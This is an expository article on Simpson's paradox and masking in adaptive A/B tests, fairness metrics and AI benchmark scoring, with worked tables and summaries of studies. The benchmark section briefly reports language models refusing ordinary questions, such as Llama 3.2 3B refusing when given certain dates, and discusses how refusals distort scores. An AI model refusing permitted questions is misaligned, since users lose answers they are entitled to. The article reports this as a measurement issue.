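An unbiased estimate still needs enough data on every variant. Fiez and colleagues therefore replace Thompson sampling with an elimination algorithm that splits traffic equally between the remaining variants. At the end of each day, the algorithm compares their cumulative gains and permanently drops any variant that is clearly behind another. The comparison uses confidence intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them, and the chance of wrongly dropping the best variant is usually set at 10%.

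Variants still in the test always get equal shares of traffic, so they also have the same mix of days. In a live test with four variants, the algorithm dropped two very poor ones after three days and gave the other two nearly 90% of the test's total traffic. In an offline comparison based on an earlier test, it lost only slightly more conversions than Thompson sampling and identified the best variant faster than any of the four alternatives. Thompson sampling almost never reached a significant result in that comparison, because it gave the losing variants too few users.

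The guarantee that the algorithm finds the best variant rests on two assumptions:

- One variant has the highest cumulative gain at the end of every day, from the first day on. It may lose on individual days, but its total must never fall behind.
- After some point, its average lead over each of the others stays above some fixed amount.

A variant that starts badly and improves later violates the first assumption. If regular customers dislike a new page layout for two weeks and then prefer it, the algorithm may permanently drop the layout before they change their minds. Fiez and colleagues accept this risk because, in several of their marketing tests with an equal traffic split, the gaps between variants stayed fairly stable even though the daily rates moved a lot. The same variant was also best every day in the offline comparison.

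### The price of the correction

Weighting by epoch or by propensity makes the estimate less precise if the split becomes extreme. For example, a variant might get 50% of the traffic on one day and 1% on the next, with the same number of users each day. If its conversion rate is stable, the plain average is fine, and the corrected estimate has 13 times the variance and 3.6 times the standard error, according to the formulas that Fiez and colleagues derive. The two estimates are equally precise if the split is constant.

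If the gap between two variants is the same every day, the analyst can recover much of this precision by giving more weight to days with a more even split. For the variant above, with 1,000 users a day and one rival, the second day would count for about 4% of the estimate instead of half. But like the regression for ramp-ups, this estimate can mislead if the gap varies from day to day.

Bandits make statistical inference harder even without drift. When several variants are equally good, Thompson sampling favours some of them by chance, so the final split can differ greatly from one run to the next. In simulations from *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026), 95% confidence intervals contained the true value clearly less than 95% of the time. Two modified versions of Thompson sampling came close to 95% but collected somewhat less reward during the test.

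### When the gaps drift too

Optimizely distinguishes drift that affects all variants equally from drift that doesn't. It defines equal drift as a change that adds the same number of percentage points to every variant's rate, so the gaps between variants stay constant.

Whether the gap between two variants counts as stable depends on how it is measured. Kim uses odds ratios. If two variants convert at 10% and 12% during the week and the first falls to 5% at the weekend, the second still wins, converting at 6.1% if the odds ratio stays constant or 7% if the difference does.

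Unequal drift is more serious because the better variant can change. The epoch estimator still gives the average gap over the test period, as it did for the football site, but that average may poorly predict next month's gap. It also comes too late to help a bandit that has already sent most users to the wrong variant. Optimizely's software resets a test's results when it detects substantial unequal drift, and the company calls the general problem an open area of research.

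Kim examined 71 tests from the fashion retailer ASOS, which yielded 86 comparisons between a variant and its control. After allowing for sampling noise, the common level varied more than the gap in all 86 comparisons, typically about 25 times as much. The gap still moved by more than noise could explain in 49 of them. In a log of recommendations from another online service, the gaps moved more than the common level, but the clicks were too sparse for a firm conclusion.

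### New methods in 2026

Kim's method corrects the traffic split as well as the estimate. After each batch of results, such as a day's, it fits a logistic regression with a common level for all variants and a gap for each one. It carries the information about the gaps over to the next batch but estimates the common level afresh. It then splits traffic by the same rule as Thompson sampling, because the gaps alone determine which variant is best.

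The simulations used ten variants and forty batches of 100,000 users. When only the level common to all variants moved, the new method ended with 99.7% of traffic on the best variant. Standard Thompson sampling averaged 63%, and in 7 of 20 runs it gave the best variant less than half of the traffic. When the gaps between variants drifted as well, the new method's share fell to 42%. Gradually giving old batches less weight raised this to 61%, but roughly doubled the lost conversions when nothing drifted.

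The stakes were much lower in simulations based on the real ASOS rates. Standard Thompson sampling ended with less than half of the traffic on the better variant in 27 of 71 tests, compared with 11 for the new method. But the variants were so similar that expected clicks differed by no more than 0.1% in 58 of the tests. Such mistakes hardly matter to a company that only wants clicks during the test. They matter more if the company then adopts the variant that got the most traffic and bases later decisions on the apparent result. Kim is an independent researcher assessing his own method, and none of these comparisons used a company's live traffic.

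Other methods make different assumptions about what stays stable. *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (2022) had already proposed a version of Thompson sampling that accounts for recorded circumstances, such as the day of the week, so it depends on the right ones having been recorded. *Adaptive A/B Testing under Nonstationary Dynamics using State-Space Models* (Shao, Wei and Wang, 2026) lets each variant's rate drift separately and estimates the average effect over the whole test. In simulations, this method was more precise than a fixed split, but its theoretical advantage holds only if the model of the drift is correct. *Trustworthy Bayesian Inference in Batch-Adaptive Experimentation* (Li, Wang and Dong, 2026), from Airbnb, mostly assumes stable rates. An extension lets rates change with the time since a user joined the test, but it keeps the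 gap between variants constant, and the evidence again comes from simulations.

Companies use adaptive tests on a large scale. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) mentions a Netflix test of prepaid cards that adaptively allocated about 125,000 visitors over two months. The paper also shows that shifting traffic can make estimates more precise than an equal split if it favours the variants whose results vary most. This analysis assumes that each variant's average stays fixed. Even then, the potential gain for conversion rates is often small. With rates of 10% and 20%, as in Optimizely's November figures, the ideal split would reduce the total squared error by only 2%.

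An equal split gives up the extra earnings but requires no assumption about how rates drift. *A/B Testing and Best-Arm Identification for Linear Bandits with Robustness to Non-Stationarity* notes that methods designed for stable rates can easily fail when rates change, while random allocation that ignores the results still reliably finds the variant with the best average over the test. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog suggests that a company planning to adopt one variant permanently may be better off without a bandit. A bandit is easier to justify for a short promotion, where only the earnings during the test matter and rates may have little time to drift.

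## Fairness metrics that depend on the grouping, since 1975

Fairness tests usually compare groups of people who face the same decision-maker, such as men and women applying to one university. As with products and models, the groups can differ in their mix of easy and hard cases.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell made the figures famous in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, published in *Science* in 1975. Many retellings mention a lawsuit against the university, but according to *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016), there was no such lawsuit.

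Applicants applied to individual departments. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the figures for six of them. The last row adds them up, using the rounded rates:

| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | +20 points |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | +5 |
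| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | −3 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | +2 |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | −4 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | +1 |
| **All six** | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.3% | −14.2 |

(DePaul's page lists 835 men for department A. This looks like a slip, because the total of 933 applicants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* implies 825.)

About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Only 7% of the women did.

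Berkeley is probably the best-known example of Simpson's paradox, but these figures show masking rather than a strict reversal, since departments C and E admitted men at a higher rate than women. Because the direction of the gap varies by department, the overall comparison depends on how the departments are weighted. The University of Pennsylvania weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. Women lead by 7 points if the weights are the men's mix of departments, but both rates are 30.3% if the weights are the women's mix.

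Nearly all of the women's lead comes from department A. Without that department, the standardised rates for both sexes are about 33%. Department A's 20-point gap does not prove a bias against men, because the table does not include applicants' qualifications. Only 108 women applied there, and they may have been stronger candidates on average than the 825 men.

The department figures give little sign that admissions committees in general preferred men, but they do not settle whether women were treated fairly. Bickel and colleagues suspected that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded, poorly funded fields before they applied. The number of places in each department also affected the overall gap in admission rates. Department A admitted about 600 of its 933 applicants and department F about 46 of 714. If the university had moved places to the departments where most women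 applied, the gap would have shrunk even if every committee had judged men and women as before.

### Demographic parity and its conditional form

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning turned these two ways of reading the figures into formal tests. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a system to give positive decisions to each group at the same rate. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, write it as

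P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

where Ŷ = 1 is a positive decision, such as admission, and S is the group. A looser version requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one. This follows the four-fifths rule, which US agencies published in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring. Berkeley's overall rates give 35/44, or 0.80, right at the limit. For the six departments the ratio is only 0.68.

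Demographic parity does not depend on who within each group gets the positive decisions. Carey and Wu point out that a system can satisfy it by selecting carefully in one group and at random in the other.

Conditional statistical parity requires equal rates within each stratum, meaning each slice defined by some variable D that the analyst accepts as a legitimate reason for different treatment:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, D = *d*) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, D = *d*) for every value *d*

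The two tests can point in opposite directions. Suppose a model approves or rejects loans for two groups:

| | Small loans | Large loans | All loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640/800 (80%) | 40/200 (20%) | 680/1,000 (68%) |
| Group B | 170/200 (85%) | 240/800 (30%) | 410/1,000 (41%) |

This is a strict Simpson reversal. The model favours group B for both loan sizes but group A overall, because most of group B's applications are for large loans. A lender could truthfully defend the model with the first two columns, and a critic could just as truthfully challenge it with the third.

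The lender could not easily satisfy both tests at once. If it approved group B's loans at group A's rates, 80% for small loans and 20% for large ones, group B's total would fall to 32%, which is 36 points behind group A's. That gap is the 60-point difference in the groups' share of small loans multiplied by the 60-point difference between the two approval rates. To bring group B's total up to 68%, the lender would have to approve at least 60% of group B's large loans, three times group A's rate. With two strata, both tests can hold exactly only if the groups have the same mix of loans or the strata have the same approval rate.

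In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) propose conditional demographic disparity as a measure that suits European discrimination law. They describe demographic parity as a group making up the same proportion of the people a system accepts as of those it rejects. In the six Berkeley departments, women were 32% of the admitted and 46% of the rejected, a disparity of 14 points. Conditional demographic disparity makes this comparison within each stratum, in this case each department. In department A, women were 15% of the admitted and 6% of the rejected. The average disparity across departments, weighted by number of applicants, is about 2 points in the women's favour.

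Wachter and colleagues designed the measure for cases in which nobody knows what the correct decision would have been, so it cannot test accuracy. They also find that European courts have often used a cruder test, based on whether the protected group makes up most of the people who lost out. Women were about 37% of all the applicants Berkeley rejected, so Berkeley would have passed this test. The test works badly for small groups, because a university could reject every applicant from a minority and still pass if it rejected more people from other groups.

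### Per-user and aggregated recommender fairness

Recommender systems raise the same problem for the people who supply the content. Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, ask whether a system gives equal exposure to items from two groups of providers, such as comments written by men and by women. Exposure depends on an item's position in the ranking, and the comparison includes only relevant items, meaning those that the user would want to see. Earlier research had measured the gap between the groups in two ways:

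- **The per-user gap** compares the average exposure of the two groups' relevant items for one user at a time, then averages the differences over users.
- **The aggregate gap** pools every pairing of a user with a relevant item and compares the two groups' averages once.

In their example, a system ranks blue and orange items for a frequent user and a casual one. Blue items rank higher for both users, but the average position is 4.7 for blue and 4.3 for orange, so orange does better in total. These positions, for instance, give those averages:

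| | Blue items | Orange items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent user | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Casual user | 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average position | 4.7 | 4.3 |

This is a strict reversal. The system has less information about the casual user and ranks that user's relevant items low. Two thirds of the blue items are relevant to the casual user, compared with one third of the orange items.

Prost and colleagues reconcile the measures by proving that the aggregate gap is the sum of two parts. Write *c*₀ and *c*₁ for the number of relevant items a user has from each group, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ for the totals over all users. Then

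Aggregate gap = Σ *Z* × *c*₀*c*₁/(*c*₀ + *c*₁) × per-user gap + Σ (*c*₁/*C*₁ − *c*₀/*C*₀) × *N* × performance

The sums run over users, and *Z* is 1/*C*₀ + 1/*C*₁. *N* is the share of all items that are irrelevant to the user, and performance is the difference in average exposure between the user's relevant and irrelevant items. The first sum adds up the per-user gaps, giving most weight to users with many relevant items from both groups. The second sum is a mix part, since *c*₁/*C*₁ − *c*₀/*C*₀ is the user's share of group 1's relevant items minus the user's share of group 0's.

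With the positions above and eight items in total, orange items rank 1.5 places lower for each user. The first sum is +1.3 places and the second is −1.7, so orange items rank about 0.3 places higher overall.

The formula also shows how a group can lose exposure overall even when the system treats it equally for every user. Its items may be relevant mainly to people the system serves badly, or to people with many relevant items, who can be shown only a few of them. In the first case, a company might improve its recommendations for the people it serves badly, such as casual users, whereas a per-user gap suggests a fault in how the system ranks the groups.

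The per-user gap is hard to measure on a real service because a company usually learns whether a user liked one item, not whether they would have liked the others. Prost and colleagues therefore reweight the data until both groups have the same mix of users, using the same logic as inverse propensity weighting. In 160 simulations, the aggregate gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, while their estimate differed by 0.9 points.

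The method was then applied to a real recommender, which occasionally picked an item at random and moved it near the top of the list. The moved item counted as relevant if the user was satisfied with it, and its exposure was based on where it would otherwise have appeared. Relevant items from one group had less exposure overall than those from the other group, but more after the reweighting.

For confidentiality, Prost and colleagues give no absolute exposure figures, and they do not name the user characteristics they controlled for. They call the result a Simpson's paradox but do not report the slices, so it may be a strict reversal or only masking.

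### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

A system can also pass a test on each of two groupings and fail when the analyst combines them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided equally by race and by sex, and a model that gives a positive decision only to black men and white women:

| Positive decisions | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
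| Black people | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White people | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies demographic parity for sex and for race, but it rejects every black woman and every white man.

This is an extreme case of masking, not a Simpson reversal, because men are 100 points ahead among black people and 100 points behind among white people, and these differences cancel. Standardising by race would not reveal the problem, because men and women already have the same racial mix, so the analyst has to look at each of the four combinations of race and sex.

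Adding attributes soon produces too many cells to check. Eighteen yes/no attributes give 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup is computationally hard in general, even for simple kinds of subgroup, although standard learning algorithms can often find it in practice. No imperfect model can be fair to every conceivable subgroup, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup. They therefore restrict the search to subgroups that a simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race and sex.

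The measure multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate of positive decisions and the overall rate. Black women in the example score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A subgroup that is 1% of the population and gets no positive decisions would score only 0.005, so a system can treat a small subgroup very badly and stay under the limit.

To train fairer models, they set up a game in which one algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model and another looks for the subgroup with the largest violation. They tried it on data about crime in US communities, using 18 protected attributes. The resulting models roughly equalised false positive rates (the share of true negatives that a model wrongly labels positive) across a large class of subgroups and were still somewhat accurate. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up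 by the same group found that models adjusted for single attributes often still had substantial violations at the intersections of those attributes.

Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, object that checking every intersection loses the statistical power that made group comparisons attractive. Kearns and colleagues do not see sample size as a large obstacle, since the data they need grow only in proportion to the number of attributes. These views conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate sample can estimate violations weighted by subgroup size, which is what Kearns and colleagues measure, but cannot give an accurate admission rate for a subgroup with ten members.

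### When a good model performs unequally

Many audits compare a model's accuracy between groups, rather than its rate of positive decisions, and treat a difference as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that such comparisons can mislead even with unlimited, representative data and the best possible model.

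For example, suppose a model knows each patient's exact risk of an illness and predicts illness whenever the risk is above 50%:

| | Risk of illness | Model's accuracy | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 5% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Medium-risk patients | 40% | 60% | 20% | 60% |

The model is right for 88% of group 1 and 74% of group 2, although it is equally accurate for both groups within each kind of patient. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the groups' different mixes of patients, as in Yule's antitoxin example. No model with the same information could do better for group 2, so a hospital that insisted on equal accuracy could achieve it only by making worse predictions for group 1. A strict reversal is also possible. If the risks in group 2 were 3% and 38%, the model would be more accurate for group 2 within both kinds of patient (97% and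 62%) but still less accurate for group 2 overall (76%, compared with 88% for group 1).

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation alongside the usual one. The analyst reweights the whole population to match the mix of the group being evaluated, then subtracts the model's performance on that reweighted population from its performance on the group. In the example, the result for group 2 is 74 − 74 = 0, so the mix explains the gap.

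Which variable to match depends on why the groups differ:

| How the groups differ | Variable that explains the gap | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Different symptoms, but the same symptoms carry the same risk | The model's inputs | The model ignores group membership, or predicts as well as possible |
| The illness is more common in one group but looks the same in both | The true outcome | The model ignores group membership |
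| The same symptoms carry different risks, or the illness looks different | The model's risk score | The model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for each group |

If the same symptoms carry different risks in different groups, an analyst who matches on symptoms will generally still find a gap between the groups. This gap suggests that group membership carries information that the inputs lack.

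Pfohl and colleagues ran simulations that largely agreed with this theory, then tested the method on US census data. For predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, matching the inputs explained much of the difference in performance between racial and ethnic groups. For predicting whether someone has public health insurance, matching them generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

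The weighted evaluation can show that a gap follows the mix of patients, but not that the gap is unavoidable, a serious limitation that they acknowledge. Suppose the model had too little training data on medium-risk patients and was right for only 45% of them in both groups. Group 2 would be harmed more because it has more of these patients, but the weighted evaluation would still show a gap of zero. If the data are also unrepresentative, for instance because some patients never reach a hospital, neither evaluation is reliable without assumptions about who is missing.

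### Gender training that changed other answers

Fairness results for language models can also be split by how much information each question gives. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to avoid gender bias and checked whether this changed the models' answers about other attributes, an effect known as bias spillover. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes.

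Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. One describes parents choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and asks who is the bad teacher. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half add information that settles the answer, such as that the female teacher has many negative reviews. The training used 3,847 gender questions and direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to make one answer more likely relative to another.

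Pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. The questions about physical appearance show what this concealed:

| Accuracy before → after | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.6% |

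The models got worse on ambiguous questions and better on clear ones, and the larger change determined whether pooled accuracy rose or fell. This is masking, although Paraschou and colleagues link it to Simpson's paradox. A strict reversal was practically impossible because each model answered almost the same questions before and after training. Mistral gave more invalid answers before training, which were left out of its score, but this changed its share of ambiguous questions by only 1.5 points and its pooled accuracy by about 0.6 points.

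The pooled gain also depends on BBQ's equal split between ambiguous and clear questions. Llama's total would have fallen if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. The equal split was not chosen to match what people really ask. A wrong answer to an ambiguous question also assigns blame or credit to someone without evidence, which may matter more than failing to answer a clear one.

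Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. The 2.1-point loss listed for Qwen on sexual orientation is probably a misprint, since its other figures imply a loss of about 0.2.

The losses on physical appearance are large enough in Mistral and Llama to be convincing, but their cause is less clear. Every training question offered two answers, while the test offered three, and the study included no comparison with a model trained the same way on an unrelated topic. The training may simply have made the models more likely to name a person. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate what the models learned about gender from what they learned about the question format.

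### Which variables may an analyst condition on?

In the loan example, whether the lender treats the two groups fairly depends on whether loan size is a legitimate reason for different approval rates. The 2,000 decisions are consistent with two explanations. Members of group B may simply want larger loans, or the lender's advisers may have steered them towards larger loans. In the second case, comparing approval rates within each loan size hides the lender's own unfairness.

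Better records could distinguish these two stories, for example by showing who first suggested each loan amount. But suppose group B needs larger loans because its members have less savings, for historical reasons that the lender had no part in. Even people who agreed on all the facts, including the causes, could still disagree about whether the lender is responsible for making up for that disadvantage.

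The causal rule for slicing helps only after an analyst has chosen the question. Sex may influence which department someone applies to, so an analyst who wants the full effect of sex on admission at Berkeley should not slice by department. An analyst who wants to know whether the committees treated similar applicants alike does need to slice by department, and also needs to know that no unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's ability, influenced both the choice of department and the admission decision.

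The variable itself may also be biased. Buyl and De Bie give the example of a system that predicts crime from arrest records. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour. Comparing people with equal numbers of arrests would then treat the arrests caused by extra policing as a legitimate difference between the groups.

Researchers disagree about who should decide how to measure fairness. Prost and colleagues leave the choice of measure and control variables to the team that runs the recommender. Pfohl and colleagues want analysts to choose control variables from knowledge of how the data arose, but they assume that accurate prediction serves fairness and leave open when that assumption is justified. Wachter and colleagues think that developers should not settle such questions alone, because only courts, legislators and regulators have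 the democratic legitimacy to decide which groups to compare and how large a disparity is unlawful. European courts have traditionally made these decisions case by case, and Wachter and colleagues want developers to supply statistics that help judges make them.

The position of Wachter and colleagues fits discrimination law best, since a company has an interest in choosing variables that make its own system look fair. It is less practical for a team that has to choose a metric quickly and may never face a court case. Wachter and colleagues also recognise that, without new regulation, the companies running these systems may be the only ones with the data and expertise to calculate the statistics. If nobody outside a company knows which variables it recorded, a court cannot ask for a different breakdown.

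## Benchmark and leaderboard scores, since 2021

A benchmark is a shared set of test items that developers use to compare models. A Simpson reversal cannot occur on a benchmark if both models answer the same items, every item belongs to exactly one slice, and the score is the unweighted share of correct answers. Both models then have the same mix of slices, so a model that is ahead in every slice is also ahead in total. An apparent reversal on such a benchmark points to a mistake in the calculation.

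Many comparisons fail at least one of these conditions. Some scores are not plain averages, some items have several tags, and models sometimes time out or refuse to answer. Developers also report results on different versions of a benchmark, and leaderboards based on users' votes give each model different prompts and opponents.

### F1 and other ratios

Accuracy is a poor score for a model that looks for rare cases, such as fraudulent payments, because a model that never flags anything is nearly always right. Evaluators often use F1 instead. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, with recall, the share of real cases that the model flags:

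F1 = 2 × real cases found / (cases flagged + real cases)

Suppose two models check the same payments, which include 100 domestic frauds and 100 foreign ones:

| | Domestic payments | Foreign payments | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 found, 100 flagged | 60 found, 300 flagged | 150 found, 400 flagged |
| Model B | 80 found, 80 flagged | 17 found, 20 flagged | 97 found, 100 flagged |
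| F1 of model A | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| F1 of model B | 0.889 | 0.283 | 0.647 |

Model A has the higher F1 in both slices and the lower F1 overall. This is a strict Simpson reversal on identical items.

The pooled F1 is an average of the slice scores, each weighted by the number of cases flagged plus the number of real cases. Foreign payments, where both models do badly, have 400 of model A's total weight of 600 (two thirds) but 120 of model B's 300 (40%). Their share is larger for A because model A raised 240 false alarms on foreign payments.

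A is not necessarily the better choice, even though averaging the two slice scores equally would put it ahead, by 0.600 to 0.586. The unequal weights result from the models' own behaviour, as they did from the faster pages in the loading-speed example, so there is no confounding to remove. A bank that has to investigate every flagged payment might prefer B, which raised 3 false alarms compared with A's 250, while one that loses a lot of money on each missed fraud might prefer A. Reporting precision and recall separately shows this trade-off, because A has higher recall and B has higher precision, both in each slice and in total.

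When two models are evaluated on the same examples, precision can reverse but recall cannot. Recall's denominator is the number of actual positives in each slice, which is the same for both models, while precision's is the number of examples each model flags, which can differ.

### Training on one score and testing on another

The gap between averaged and pooled scores also matters during training. Models are trained using a score averaged over individual examples, but the final evaluation often adds up counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the difference between the two results in natural language processing (NLP) and called it Simpson's bias, in *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*.

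Accuracy has no such bias, because every example adds one to the denominator. The bias can affect precision, recall, the Dice coefficient (another name for F1 on a yes/no task) and macro-F1, which averages F1 over several classes. It can also affect BLEU, which scores a translation based on how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

The mismatch is severe for the Dice coefficient. To make it usable on a single example, engineers add a constant γ to the top and bottom of the fraction. A right answer then scores 1 and a wrong answer scores γ/(1 + γ), or 0.5 if γ is 1. The average of these scores is

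1 − error rate / (1 + γ)

This increases with accuracy for every value of γ. A team that chose F1 because accuracy was unsuitable would therefore still be optimising accuracy.

The experiments covered paraphrase recognition, finding names in German text, and machine translation. Yuan and colleagues compared successive versions of each model during training and counted how often the averaged and pooled scores moved in opposite directions. This happened in 59 of 115 steps on one paraphrase dataset, 46 of 100 on another, and 77 of 195 in translation. The rate on the paraphrase data is about what would be expected if the two scores were unrelated. These steps may not be strict Simpson reversals, because an average can rise while the scores on many individual examples fall.

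The effect on the finished models is less certain. Yuan and colleagues compared training with a Dice-based score to training with cross-entropy, a standard alternative that does not target F1:

| F1 of the finished model | Cross-entropy | Dice-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, first dataset | 89.78 | 89.00 |
| Paraphrases, second dataset | 87.84 | 87.39 |
| German names | 86.14 | 82.61 |

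Training on an objective that resembles F1 gave a lower F1 each time, but only the last gap is large. The two methods also differ in other ways, so Simpson's bias may not explain the whole gap. Training a model on the pooled F1 itself would test this directly, but Yuan and colleagues could not easily do so because the gradient of pooled F1 is hard to estimate from small batches.

### Overlapping tags

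Benchmarks often tag items by topic or skill, and one item can have several tags. Suppose two models answer 60 questions, of which 20 involve only maths, 20 only coding and 20 both:

| | Only maths | Only coding | Both | All with maths tag | All with coding tag | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10/20 | 10/20 | 15/20 | 25/40 | 25/40 | 35/60 |
| Model B | 13/20 | 13/20 | 10/20 | 23/40 | 23/40 | 36/60 |
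| A's lead | −3 | −3 | +5 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

Model A scores higher on both tags but gets one fewer question right overall. Its five-question lead on questions with both tags counts twice in the tag results but only once in the total.

This is not strictly a Simpson reversal, because the tags overlap. If the evaluator divides the questions into the three separate groups, B wins two and A wins one. Untagged items can cause a similar conflict, since they count towards the total but not towards any tag.

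### Timeouts, refusals and errors

Models that start with the same items can still end up with different mixes if the evaluator drops the ones they fail to answer. Suppose a benchmark has 400 short programming tasks and 100 long ones. Model B times out on 60 of the long tasks, and the evaluator leaves those out of its score:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All scored tasks | Timeouts counted as wrong |
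|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 320/400 (80%) | 30/100 (30%) | 350/500 (70.0%) | 350/500 (70.0%) |
| Model B | 316/400 (79%) | 10/40 (25%) | 326/440 (74.1%) | 326/500 (65.2%) |

Dropping the timeouts creates a strict Simpson reversal, and counting them as wrong removes it. The evaluator could also compare the models on the 440 tasks that both finished. That would give both models the same mix of tasks, but it would ignore that B could not finish the other 60.

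Developers have dropped different tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must change a program's code so that certain tests pass. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 but later releases on all 500. Epoch AI used 484 in its own evaluations. Tasks were typically left out because their tests needed network access or because software versions were incompatible.

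The missing tasks probably have a small effect. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard would be 59.8% without the tasks Epoch excludes and 59.9% with them. The number of missing tasks also limits the possible error. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score between about 71.5% and 76% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. However, the gap between leading models can be smaller than that range.

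Some benchmarks give every model the same denominator by counting every missing answer as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, does this partly so that models cannot raise their accuracy by skipping difficult questions. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, also scores failed responses as zero.

In its results, only four of 17 models that each got 236 questions returned any blank answers. Ministral 3 14B Base returned 22, GPT-OSS 120B returned 7, and Claude Fable 5 and Gemma 4 26B returned 6 each. Dropping the blanks would have raised the Ministral model's average score by about a tenth but left the averages of the 13 models without blanks unchanged. In a second run with 2,131 variants of the questions, another Ministral model failed to produce a usable response to 757, more than a third.

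Counting failures as wrong prevents a reversal, but it mixes a model's ability with its refusals and with software faults. Four of Gemma's blanks in the first run were caused by a missing answer field. In a part of *JMed48k* with the images removed, GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing, which was sensible but counted as wrong. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that stating certain dates in Llama 3.2 3B's instructions made it refuse questions, which lowered its score. The paper recommends reporting refusal rates alongside accuracy.

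*Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) filtered out refusals before scoring, which left 11,515 of 15,000 questions for each model. The filtering causes no reversal if the same questions remain for every model, but the scores then apply only to those questions. The excluded questions were typically about personal experiences, emotions or physical sensations.

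### Different versions of a benchmark

A new version of a benchmark can change the mix of tasks much more than dropping a few tasks does. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to create the 500-problem Verified set. They removed problems with vague instructions, unreliable tests or tests that rejected correct solutions.

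Suppose model A solves 60% of the 500 selected problems and 20% of the other 1,199, so its score on all 1,699 is 31.8%. Model B solves 50% of the selected problems, and its developer reports only that result. B appears to be 18 points ahead, but A is 10 points better on the 500 problems both attempted.

Standardising over all 1,699 problems is impossible because nobody has tested B on the other 1,199. The evaluator can still compare the models on the 500 problems both were tested on, if A's developer published results for each problem. A headline score should therefore come with the name of the benchmark version and the number of problems tested.

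### How to weight categories

A plain average gives every item the same weight, so the largest categories have the most influence. Some benchmarks instead score each category separately and average those scores. The two methods can rank models differently even when every model answers every item.

In the earlier example with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, model A led 85.0% to 84.7%. If the two categories are weighted equally, model B leads 71.5% to 65.0%. The winner changes because model A is better on the easy questions and model B is better on the hard ones.

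Language models often have different strengths. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted test items by subject, skill and cultural specificity, and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science and the category for art and sports. Among pairs whose total scores were within 5 percentage points, the typical gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 between subject profiles. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that a single topic can dominate the total score, as biology does in the science benchmark ARC-Easy.

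If all categories are weighted equally, one with 20 questions counts as much as one with 2,000, so a few lucky guesses in the smaller one could noticeably change the total. The best weights depend on what the model is for. A company that wants a coding assistant has little reason to weight history and programming equally.

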